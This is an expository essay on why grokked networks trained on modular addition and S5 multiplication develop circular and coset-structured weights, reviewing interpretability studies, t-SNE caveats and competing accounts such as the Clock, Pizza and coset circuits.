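# Why the embeddings of grokked networks mirror the operation they learned

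## What Power and colleagues plotted and what they saw

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples perfectly but keeps getting unseen examples wrong for a long time, then starts getting them right with no change to the data or the training procedure. Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, a short paper about small networks that learn tables of mathematical operations. The paper also includes two pictures of trained weights, which show structure that nobody had given the networks. In one, the numbers from 0 to 96 lie along a ring. In the other, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects fall into clusters that match cosets, a kind of grouping already known in group theory.

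### Tables of arbitrary symbols

An operation table lists the result of combining every pair of elements in some set. This small one has three entries missing:

| ∘ | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | e | d | a | c | b |
| **b** | d | ? | b | e | c |
| **c** | a | b | c | d | e |
| **d** | c | e | d | ? | a |
| **e** | b | ? | e | a | d |

The letters and their alphabetical order are arbitrary. Combining any symbol with c leaves that symbol unchanged, so c behaves like zero. Starting from c and repeatedly combining with a gives a, e, b, d and then c again. The five symbols can therefore be arranged in a ring, and if c is 0, then a, e, b and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table is addition mod 5, which is ordinary addition that keeps only the remainder after division by 5. The missing entries can now be calculated. Since b is 3, b ∘ b is 6, which leaves remainder 1, so the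 answer is a.

Stepping by e instead of a gives the symbols in the order e, d, a, b, c. This order also forms a ring and fills the gaps correctly, and nothing in the table is a reason to prefer one ring over the other.

Power and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this puzzle. They represented each element as a single symbol. The symbol for 12 had no built-in relation to the symbol for 13, and the symbol for a permutation did not show how it rearranged anything. If the trained weights put the symbols in some order, the network must have learned that order from the equations.

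Most of the tables came from formulas in arithmetic mod 97. Others came from products in S5, the set of all 120 permutations of five objects, where multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The numbers mod 97 under addition and S5 are both groups, meaning that the operation is associative, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. In S5 the order of the factors matters.

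A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation, and a coset is the set you get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. Under addition mod 6, for example, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and adding 1 or 2 to its elements gives its other two cosets, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The cosets of a subgroup are all the same size, and each element of the group belongs to exactly one of them. S5 has many subgroups. The largest, apart from S5 itself, is A5, which contains the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce. Its only other coset contains the 60 odd permutations. Addition mod 97 has no subgroups except {0} and the whole group, because 97 is prime and the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group.

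### The network and the long delay

Every network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters, not counting embeddings. Its width was 128, so it represented each position in its input as a list of 128 numbers. It read an equation as a sequence of symbols (first element, operation sign, second element, equals sign) and was trained to predict the answer. Addition mod 97 gives 9,409 equations and multiplication in S5 gives 14,400. The networks trained on a random share of these, and the rest formed the validation set.

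In most experiments, Power and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with a weight decay of 1, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero. Each batch held 512 equations or half the training set, whichever was smaller, and training usually ran for up to 100,000 steps. OpenAI later released the code.

Two of the network's weight matrices have an entry for each symbol, and it is easy to mix them up. The input embedding is the vector by which the network represents a symbol when it reads it. The output layer, or unembedding, sits at the other end and has one row per possible answer. If $h$ is the vector of 128 numbers that the network has computed by the end of the equation, and $w_c$ is the row for answer $c$, then the score for that answer, its logit, is

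$$\text{logit}(c) = w_c \cdot h .$$

The prediction is the answer with the highest logit. So two answers with nearly equal rows get nearly equal scores whatever the question.

The paper's main example of grokking is division mod 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the division table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level, and the network showed very little sign of generalizing during the first 100,000.

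During that delay, the training data did little to force the network towards a general rule. Power and colleagues also replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy at about the same point as before. Since a network of this size can store the table, wrong entries included, the order in its weights needs explaining.

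### The two plots

To see what generalizing networks had learned, Power and colleagues plotted the output layers of two networks, one trained on modular addition and the other on S5. They drew each row of a layer's matrix as a point in the plane using t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together.

In the addition plot, each point is a number from 0 to 96. Lines join each x to x + 8 (mod 97), and each point's colour shows its remainder after division by 8. Power and colleagues describe a "number line" that shows the circular topology of modular addition.

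The colours follow from the lines. Starting at 0, the line passes through 8, 16 and so on up to 96, which is thirteen numbers of one colour. The next step goes past 97 and wraps around to 7. From there the line passes through the twelve numbers with remainder 7, then the twelve with remainder 6, and so on until it reaches 89 and returns to 0. One circuit therefore passes through all 97 numbers in eight arcs of solid colour. These colour classes are not cosets, since addition mod 97 has no nontrivial cosets. The number 8 is specific to this network, just as stepping by e was one of several options in the small table. The next section explains where such a number comes from.

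In the S5 plot, each point is a permutation. According to the caption, each cluster is a coset of the subgroup generated by (0 3)(1 4) and (1 2)(3 4), or of one of its conjugates. The first generator swaps object 0 with 3 and 1 with 4, and the second swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Combining them in every possible way gives ten permutations, the rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon whose corners are labeled 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 in order. S5 has 120 permutations, so the subgroup has twelve cosets.

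A conjugate is the same subgroup with the five objects renamed, which here means a pentagon with its corners labelled in another order. It makes sense for the caption to allow for conjugates because the order of multiplication matters in S5. Multiplying a subgroup $H$ from the left by $g$ gives the left coset $gH$, which is also a right coset of the conjugate $gHg^{-1}$. The twelve left cosets of one such subgroup are therefore right cosets of several different conjugates.

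Both plots show rows of the output layer, so they show how the network represents answers. The paper uses the word "embeddings" loosely, which has encouraged people to read the plots as showing how the network represents its inputs. The two representations can differ, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found in *A Toy Model of Universality* when they tried to reproduce the S5 plot using a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. When they applied t-SNE to the output layer, the coset clusters did not appear. The input embeddings did cluster by coset, but the subgroup had twelve elements instead of ten and changed from run to run. They were unsure whether that variation meant anything, given the randomness in t-SNE.

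Power and colleagues claimed only that the plots clearly reflected the mathematics "for some networks", and that the structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They did not report how many networks they examined or how many showed no structure. They also gave no numerical measure of how ring-like or clustered the rows were. They printed no plots from before generalization, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether the structure appeared together with the jump in accuracy or had been building up earlier. Later researchers had to follow the weights through training to find out.

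### How far to trust a t-SNE plot

The choice of t-SNE adds a difficulty of its own. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in 2008. It first turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between each two of the original points into a closeness $s_{ij}$, which falls quickly towards zero as the distance grows, and then divides by the total to get a probability of being neighbours:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} s_{ik}} .$$

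The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, and rescaling, gives one value $p_{ij}$ for each pair. In the plot, points $y_i$ and $y_j$ have a similarity $q_{ij}$ proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$. The algorithm then moves the plotted points to reduce the sum of $p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as far as it can. Drawing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum. If two points were never close, $p_{ij}$ is almost zero, and the exact distance between them in the plot hardly matters.

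So t-SNE tends to preserve neighbourhoods but not large distances. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed the effects in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* by plotting data whose true shape they knew. The sizes of clusters in the plots meant nothing, and often neither did the gaps between them. At a low perplexity, random noise in 100 dimensions formed convincing clumps.

Their examples with loops are directly relevant to the addition plot. In five runs at the same low perplexity, a knotted closed curve came out as a circle twice and with false breaks three times. When one cloud of points surrounded a much tighter one, the outer cloud appeared as a ring at one setting, although there was no ring in the data. They advise looking at several plots with different perplexities, but Power and colleagues printed only one per operation.

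Later proofs made the warning about clusters more precise. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding the same constant to all the squared distances leaves t-SNE's output unchanged to show that any t-SNE plot, however crisp its clusters, could have come from points that are all almost exactly the same distance apart. The S5 rows could be arranged this way, since 120 equidistant points need 119 dimensions and the rows have 128. t-SNE can also fail in the opposite direction. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, proved that the best possible t-SNE plot of exactly equidistant points puts them all in one spot. But Bergam and colleagues also note earlier proofs that t-SNE does display clusters that are well separated in the data.

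The patterns in the two pictures are still unlikely to be accidental. The algorithm received only the rows of weights. It had no information about which number is 8 more than which, or which permutations share a coset, and Power and colleagues added the lines and colours afterwards. If the ring were spurious, the numbers would appear round it in no particular order. Ninety-seven labelled points can go round a circle in 96!/2 different orders, and neighbours differ by a constant step in only 48 of them, so even someone who picked the step after seeing the plot could not expect to find one that works by luck. Luck would not be expected to group 120 permutations by coset either. The plots are good evidence about which answers have similar rows, but poor evidence about how similar those rows are, how round the ring is, or how much of the weight matrix the pattern accounts for.

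Principal component analysis (PCA) can answer some of that, because it only projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most, without rearranging them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) applied it to a simple non-transformer network trained on addition mod 97. The output rows lay on a circle, and so did the input embeddings once the researchers had relabelled the numbers to undo the step the network had learned, which shows that the ring does not depend on t-SNE. The output matrix was also close to two-dimensional, so the circle was nearly all there was to see in that network.

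The S5 clusters have weaker support. Chughtai and colleagues applied PCA to the output layer and found only two clusters, the even and the odd permutations. This is consistent with Power and colleagues' twelve clusters, because all ten permutations in their subgroup are even, so each cluster must be entirely even or entirely odd. But it doesn't confirm them, since a split into two halves doesn't show whether there is a finer split into twelve.

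In their discussion, Power and colleagues wrote that for modular arithmetic the topology of the embeddings "tends to be circles or cylinders", and that networks organize the symbols by various remainders in an idiosyncratic way. They also speculated that such pictures might one day help people gain intuitions about unfamiliar mathematical objects. Their figure suggests this would be hard. The ring is easy to recognize because someone knew to join each x to x + 8, and a reader who already has a list of the subgroups of S5 can identify the clusters as cosets. For an operation that nobody understood, the same plot would be a scatter of unlabelled points, and most of the effort would go into finding the right lines to draw.

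## How networks use circles to add modulo a prime

Hours on a clock add mod 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small transformer trained on addition mod 113 works similarly. It uses five clocks at once, and none has the numbers in their usual order.

Their network had one layer, where Power and colleagues used two. Its inputs had the form "a b =", and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with a weight decay of 1. It also grokked, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on unseen sums after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

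### From numbers to angles and back

A circle of frequency $k$ places the number $x$ at the angle $\theta_k(x) = 2\pi kx/p$. The network's input embedding contains $\cos\theta_k(x)$ and $\sin\theta_k(x)$ for a few frequencies. This is easy because the embedding is a lookup table that can store any values.

The next step is to find the angle of $a+b$, using the trigonometric addition formulas:

$$\cos\theta_k(a+b) = \cos\theta_k(a)\cos\theta_k(b) - \sin\theta_k(a)\sin\theta_k(b)$$
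$$\sin\theta_k(a+b) = \sin\theta_k(a)\cos\theta_k(b) + \cos\theta_k(a)\sin\theta_k(b)$$

Here each term multiplies a factor that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Products are harder for a network to compute than sums, because most of its operations add up inputs with fixed weights. In this network the products come partly from attention, which multiplies information about the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs, and partly from the 512 hidden neurons that follow, which apply ReLU, replacing negative values with zero.

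The output layer then compares the result with every possible answer $c$. Another trigonometric formula turns the comparison into a weighted sum of the two values already computed:

$$\cos\theta_k(a+b-c) = \cos\theta_k(a+b)\cos\theta_k(c) + \sin\theta_k(a+b)\sin\theta_k(c)$$

Adding up the frequencies, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each, gives the score:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

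Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For example, 50 + 80 is 17 mod 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round the circle and 80 is 103/113 of the way round. These add up to one full turn plus 12/113 of another, which is the position of 17.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin between the right answer and the closest wrong ones would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so the two cosines nearly cancel. If all five of the network's frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, an answer off by 8 would score about 1.4, and one off by 16 would score about 2.6.

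### Why the output rows lie on circles

The score for $c$ is also the product $w_c \cdot h$ of the output layer's row for $c$ and the vector computed from the question. If the scores follow the formula above, then $w_c \cdot h$ must be a mixture of $\cos\theta_k(c)$ and $\sin\theta_k(c)$ for every $h$ that the network produces. This forces the rows to have the form

$$w_c = \sum_k \left[\cos\theta_k(c)\,u_k + \sin\theta_k(c)\,v_k\right] + r_c,$$

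where the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the same for all answers, and $r_c$ is at right angles to every $h$ and so never affects a score. As $c$ runs through the numbers, each bracket goes round a circle if $u_k$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular and equally long, and round an ellipse otherwise. The rows have to go round in this way because the network scores answers by comparing angles. Weight decay tends to shrink the useless part $r_c$, which may be one reason why Power and colleagues saw clearer structure in networks trained with it.

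Nanda and colleagues checked this on the combined matrix that maps the hidden neurons to the scores. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into sines and cosines. Only five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. The input embedding had one more frequency, which later parts of the network hardly used.

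A weighted sum of five cosines also explained 95% of the variance in the scores. There are more than 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, but the fit has only five adjustable numbers.

### Removing the circles

A good fit could describe something the network doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

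| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with formulas that use a single frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Delete everything in the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions in the hidden neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

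All but the last of these losses are negligible, so the small improvements matter little in practice. It matters more that the network still works with only the ten directions and does worse than guessing without them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network. Deleting these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for other primes and for deeper networks.

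These experiments give strong evidence that the circles produce the answers, but less complete evidence about how the network multiplies. The single-frequency formulas did not fit 79 of the hidden neurons well, and two of the four attention heads seemed mainly to amplify the embeddings.

### Where the step of 8 comes from

Power and colleagues did not report the frequencies of the network that produced their ring, but their caption gives enough information to calculate a likely one. The calculation assumes that $p$ was 97, the modulus in their list of operations.

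On a circle of frequency 12, adding 8 to a number moves it 8 × 12 = 96 places around a circle of 97, which is the same as moving it one place backwards. So $x$ and $x+8$ are neighbours, and moving from neighbour to neighbour traces the eight coloured arcs of the plot. Adding 1 moves a number 12 places, into the next arc.

The same calculation works for any frequency $k$. Its step size $d$ is the inverse of $k$ mod $p$, and adding $d$ moves a number one place forwards. For frequency 12 the inverse is 89, or −8, and the sign only affects the direction. This explains why the remainders looked idiosyncratic to Power and colleagues, since a different frequency has a different step. Most steps would be much harder to spot. Frequency 10 has a step of 29, so colouring the numbers by their remainder mod 29 would produce 29 arcs of three or four numbers each. Only eight of the 48 distinct frequencies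 mod 97 have a step of 8 or less.

The ring is harder to see when a network has several large circles. If the circles lie in perpendicular planes and $A_k$ is the squared radius of the circle of frequency $k$, the distance between two output rows is given by

$$\|w_x - w_y\|^2 = 2\sum_k A_k\left[1-\cos\frac{2\pi k(x-y)}{p}\right].$$

The distance depends only on $x-y$, so every number has the same pattern of near and far neighbours. If one circle is much larger than the rest, the distance grows steadily with each step around it for the first half turn, so t-SNE can draw a ring. With several circles of similar size, the nearest neighbours can be numbers that are fairly close on all of them without being adjacent on any.

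In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, frequency 14 also makes $x$ and $x+8$ neighbours mod 113, because 14 × 8 = 112. But if the network's five circles were equally large, the row for $x$ would be closer to the row for $x+16$ than to the row for $x+8$, by the same sums that gave 2.6 and 1.4 earlier. Joining each $x$ to $x+8$ would then probably not reveal a neat ring, even though the network uses that circle. So the clean ring in Power and colleagues' plot suggests that frequency 12 dominated the output layer, and a network whose plot has no ring could still have circles.

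### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether a network with circular embeddings must be adding angles. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight every position equally. The fixed attention can add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ but can't multiply them. Both kinds of transformer put their input embeddings on circles.

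They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and proposed that the network with fixed attention used another one, the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the lines divide the disc into slices, one opposite pair for each answer. The direction of the line is half the angle that the network needs, and the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and does not change when $t$ moves by half a turn. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. For a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

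$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not contain $c$, so the argument about the output rows applies to both algorithms. We therefore can't tell from a ring in the output layer which one a network uses.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer reached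 100% with the same number. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

The network with fixed attention had three more circles at twice the frequencies. Doubling the frequency brings numbers on opposite sides of a circle together, so these circles give strong signals for the pairs that the others handle badly. With all six circles, the network reached 100% accuracy.

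Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort many networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ affect a score. It was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends mostly on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. As they varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one type to the other, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch.

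Many of the networks fit neither description. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some PCA plots showed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve instead of a circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced such plots to a mismatch of frequencies. If the first principal component comes from one circle and the second from another, plotting them against each other gives a looping curve even though the network has both circles. This explains the odd shapes but perhaps not the low percentages, because Zhong and colleagues' measure checks whether each of the first four components is a single wave of any frequency. A network could therefore pass with components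 from different circles. PCA might also blend circles of similar size into components that are not single waves, which would make a network fail despite having circles.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general strategy. They multiply every number by the step size $d$, which puts the numbers back in their usual order round the circle and makes neurons of different frequencies look alike. They then define an approximate coset as a run of numbers

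$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\},$$

or in other words a stretch of neighbours on the circle.

The name makes sense if you compare two moduli. At frequency 11 mod 66, adding 6 moves a number by exactly one full turn, so all the numbers with the same remainder mod 6 land on one point and form an ordinary coset. Mod 67, adding 6 falls short of a full turn by 1/67, and the coset spreads into an arc. Power and colleagues' ring fits this description well. At frequency 12 mod 96, the numbers would form eight cosets, one for each remainder mod 8, and each coset would land on a single point. Mod 97, each point spreads into one of the eight coloured arcs.

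McCracken and colleagues found that most neurons in the first layer add a wave in $a$ to a wave of the same frequency in $b$, and ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. Each neuron is therefore active only on approximate cosets. One frequency narrows the answer down to a stretch of its circle, and several frequencies together identify it. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you determine a number mod 91 from its remainders mod 7 and mod 13.

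They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. With $m$ frequencies chosen at random and equally weighted, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a margin of about $0.16m$ and a probability of one half, this reduces to $m > \ln n$. For 113 that means five frequencies, the number in Nanda and colleagues' main network. The close match is partly luck, because other choices of $\delta$ and $\rho$ give other numbers, and the derivation relies on approximations. The logarithmic growth has better support, since it also appeared in networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on moduli from single digits into the thousands.

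The general strategy covers both the Clock and the Pizza, but it is so broad that finding it in two networks doesn't show whether they multiply in the same way. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response is a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets.

### Discs where the Clock should be

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at that question directly. They took all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together, recorded their values before ReLU for every pair $(a,b)$, and applied PCA. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the pairs should lie on a circle according to their sum. If it had only added the embeddings, they should fill a disc, with coordinates

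$$\big(\cos\theta_k(a)+\cos\theta_k(b),\ \sin\theta_k(a)+\sin\theta_k(b)\big).$$

The disc appeared in both types of transformer, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. One of the networks tested was Zhong and colleagues' own example of a Clock, downloaded from the original code release. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, in which $a$ and $b$ each kept their own circle and the variance was spread evenly over four dimensions. Adding the two circles turns this torus into the disc.

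To see how general this was, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, or 2,812 in all. (Their main text can be read as giving 703 as the total, but according to two appendices it is the number per architecture.) For each neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activated it most. In both types of transformer, these pairs were concentrated near $a=b$, as expected from the disc. By one measure, the distance between the two transformer types' distributions was 0.034, and each was at least 0.17 from those of the networks with side-by-side inputs.

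They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, which goes further than their evidence. They trained on 90% of the sums mod 59 with very little weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the sums mod 113 with strong weight decay. The two types of transformer still differed by 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their own table. They also report that in networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons contain a wave that depends directly on $a+b$, as well as the separate waves in $a$ and $b$. In those neurons, attention has already done some of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

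## Why permutations cluster by coset

Rotating a point around a circle by two angles gives the same result in either order. This suits addition, where order doesn't matter either, but order usually matters for permutations. For example, suppose five objects are in places 0 to 4, and $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$. If $a$ swaps the contents of places 0 and 1, and $b$ swaps those of 1 and 2, then $ab$ moves the object in place 2 to place 0, while $ba$ moves it to place 1. A network that assigned each permutation an angle and added the angles would produce the same output for $ab$ and $ba$.

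Matrices can represent permutations because order matters in matrix multiplication too. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent blocks. For addition mod $p$, the circles of the previous section play this role. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of size 1 assigns 1 to every permutation, and the other, the sign, assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The standard representation, of size 4, is the easiest larger one to picture. Five points in four-dimensional space can all be equally far apart, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions, and each permutation of the five points is a rotation or reflection of the figure they form.

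### The pentagon group

Each cluster in Power and colleagues' S5 plot is a coset of $H$ or of one of its conjugates, where $H$ is the group of ten symmetries of a pentagon with corners labelled 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 in order. Two reflections, (1 2)(3 4) and (0 3)(1 4), generate $H$. Doing the first and then the second sends 0 to 3, 3 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 0, which is a rotation by one corner. Repeating this rotation gives all five rotations, and combining them with a reflection gives the five reflections.

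Each left coset $gH$ corresponds to one way of placing five labels around a pentagon, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same. There are twelve such arrangements, and all the permutations in a coset turn the original arrangement into the same new one.

Each left coset of $H$ is also a right coset of a conjugate, because $g^{-1}g$ cancels:

$$gH = (gHg^{-1})\,g .$$

The conjugate $gHg^{-1}$ is the symmetry group of the new pentagon. A pentagon has the same symmetries as the star formed by joining every second corner, so the twelve pentagons have only six different symmetry groups. Describing the twelve left cosets of $H$ as right cosets requires all six groups.

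### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply permutations by multiplying matrices. Their main network has separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output layer. In their account, it works in three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer computes the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.
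3. The output layer scores each answer $c$ by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries: $\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$.

The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which means $c=ab$. In the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other, because every permutation except the identity moves at least two objects.

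The main S5 network used only the standard and sign representations. They accounted for almost all the variance in the embeddings and 94% in the output layer, and their traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the standard representation of $ab$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from treating all 120 answers as equally likely. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' approximations with exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. They found similar patterns in seven groups, including S6 and A5, and in both transformers and networks with one hidden layer.

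The second step is the weak point, because it is not obvious how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies matrices. For the standard representation, the entries of $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons, and $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately explained most of the rest. The deletions show that the network depends on the product, but not how the neurons compute it.

### Ruling out answers

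In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network 128 times on S5 and 100 times on S6, and came to a different conclusion. The input to each neuron's ReLU is the sum of one part that depends on $a$ and another that depends on $b$. In nearly all the neurons, each part took only a few distinct values and was almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

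Suppose a neuron tests whether $ab$ moves the object in place 4 to place 0. Let $j$ be the place where $b$ puts that object, and let $i$ be the place whose object $a$ moves to place 0. The neuron receives $v_i$ from $a$ and $-v_j$ from $b$, where the five values of $v$ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The sum is zero exactly when $i=j$, which is when $ab$ makes the move. The permutations $a$ with the same $i$ form a right coset of the subgroup that fixes place 0, while the permutations $b$ with the same $j$ form a left coset of a conjugate of that subgroup, the one that fixes place 4.

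If the sum is not zero, the output layer lowers the scores of the 24 answers that would move an object from 4 to 0. ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, but another neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. Across 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, every wrong answer has its score lowered at least once, and the right answer's score is never lowered. Stander and colleagues also found circuits for other subgroups, and every network had sign neurons.

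They tested this by changing the networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left part only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

Reversing one sign stops the two parts from cancelling, while the absolute value responds to both positive and negative sums. The results of deleting neurons also fit this explanation. In the median network, 24 of the 128 neurons failed a strict test of being constant on cosets, and removing them left the accuracy at 100%.

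Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account for their networks because, apart from the sign, they could find neither stored matrices nor matrix multiplication. The account also didn't explain why neurons were constant on cosets or why the absolute value helped. Output weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons for the same coset, but about zero between neurons that shared only a conjugacy class of subgroups. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't match one to one. In one of their examples, circuits for the pentagon group used one representation of size 5 in some runs and the other in different runs, yet behaved identically.

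### Two descriptions of the same weights

The scores can't settle the dispute, because counting shared cosets ranks the answers in the same order as taking traces. For each pair of places, 24 permutations move an object from the first to the second, and these form a coset. The number of such cosets that contain both $ab$ and $c$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. This equals the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves where they are, which is one more than its trace in the standard representation.

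The pentagon cosets allow a similar calculation, which neither paper carries out for Power and colleagues' plot. A function that is constant on the twelve left cosets of $H$ has twelve free values. Averaging a representation's trace over the ten elements of $H$ shows how many times it occurs among these functions:

| Representation | Identity | Each of 4 rotations | Each of 5 reflections | Average |
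|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1, constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 1, sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 4, both | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size 5, both | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Size 6 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The twelve dimensions split into 1 + 1 + 5 + 5. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) list the same split in a table of subgroups in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Researchers could correctly describe an output layer with perfect pentagon clusters as either a coset code or a few irreducible representations. Such a layer would differ from Chughtai and colleagues' main network, which relied on a representation of size 4.

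The twelve clusters may form without neurons for the pentagon group. Adding to this group the ten permutations that turn the pentagon into its star gives a subgroup of 20 elements with six cosets. The added permutations are all odd, so splitting each coset into even and odd halves gives exactly the twelve pentagon cosets. Stander and colleagues first noticed coset neurons through this 20-element subgroup. A network that combined neurons for this subgroup's cosets with sign neurons could produce Power and colleagues' clusters.

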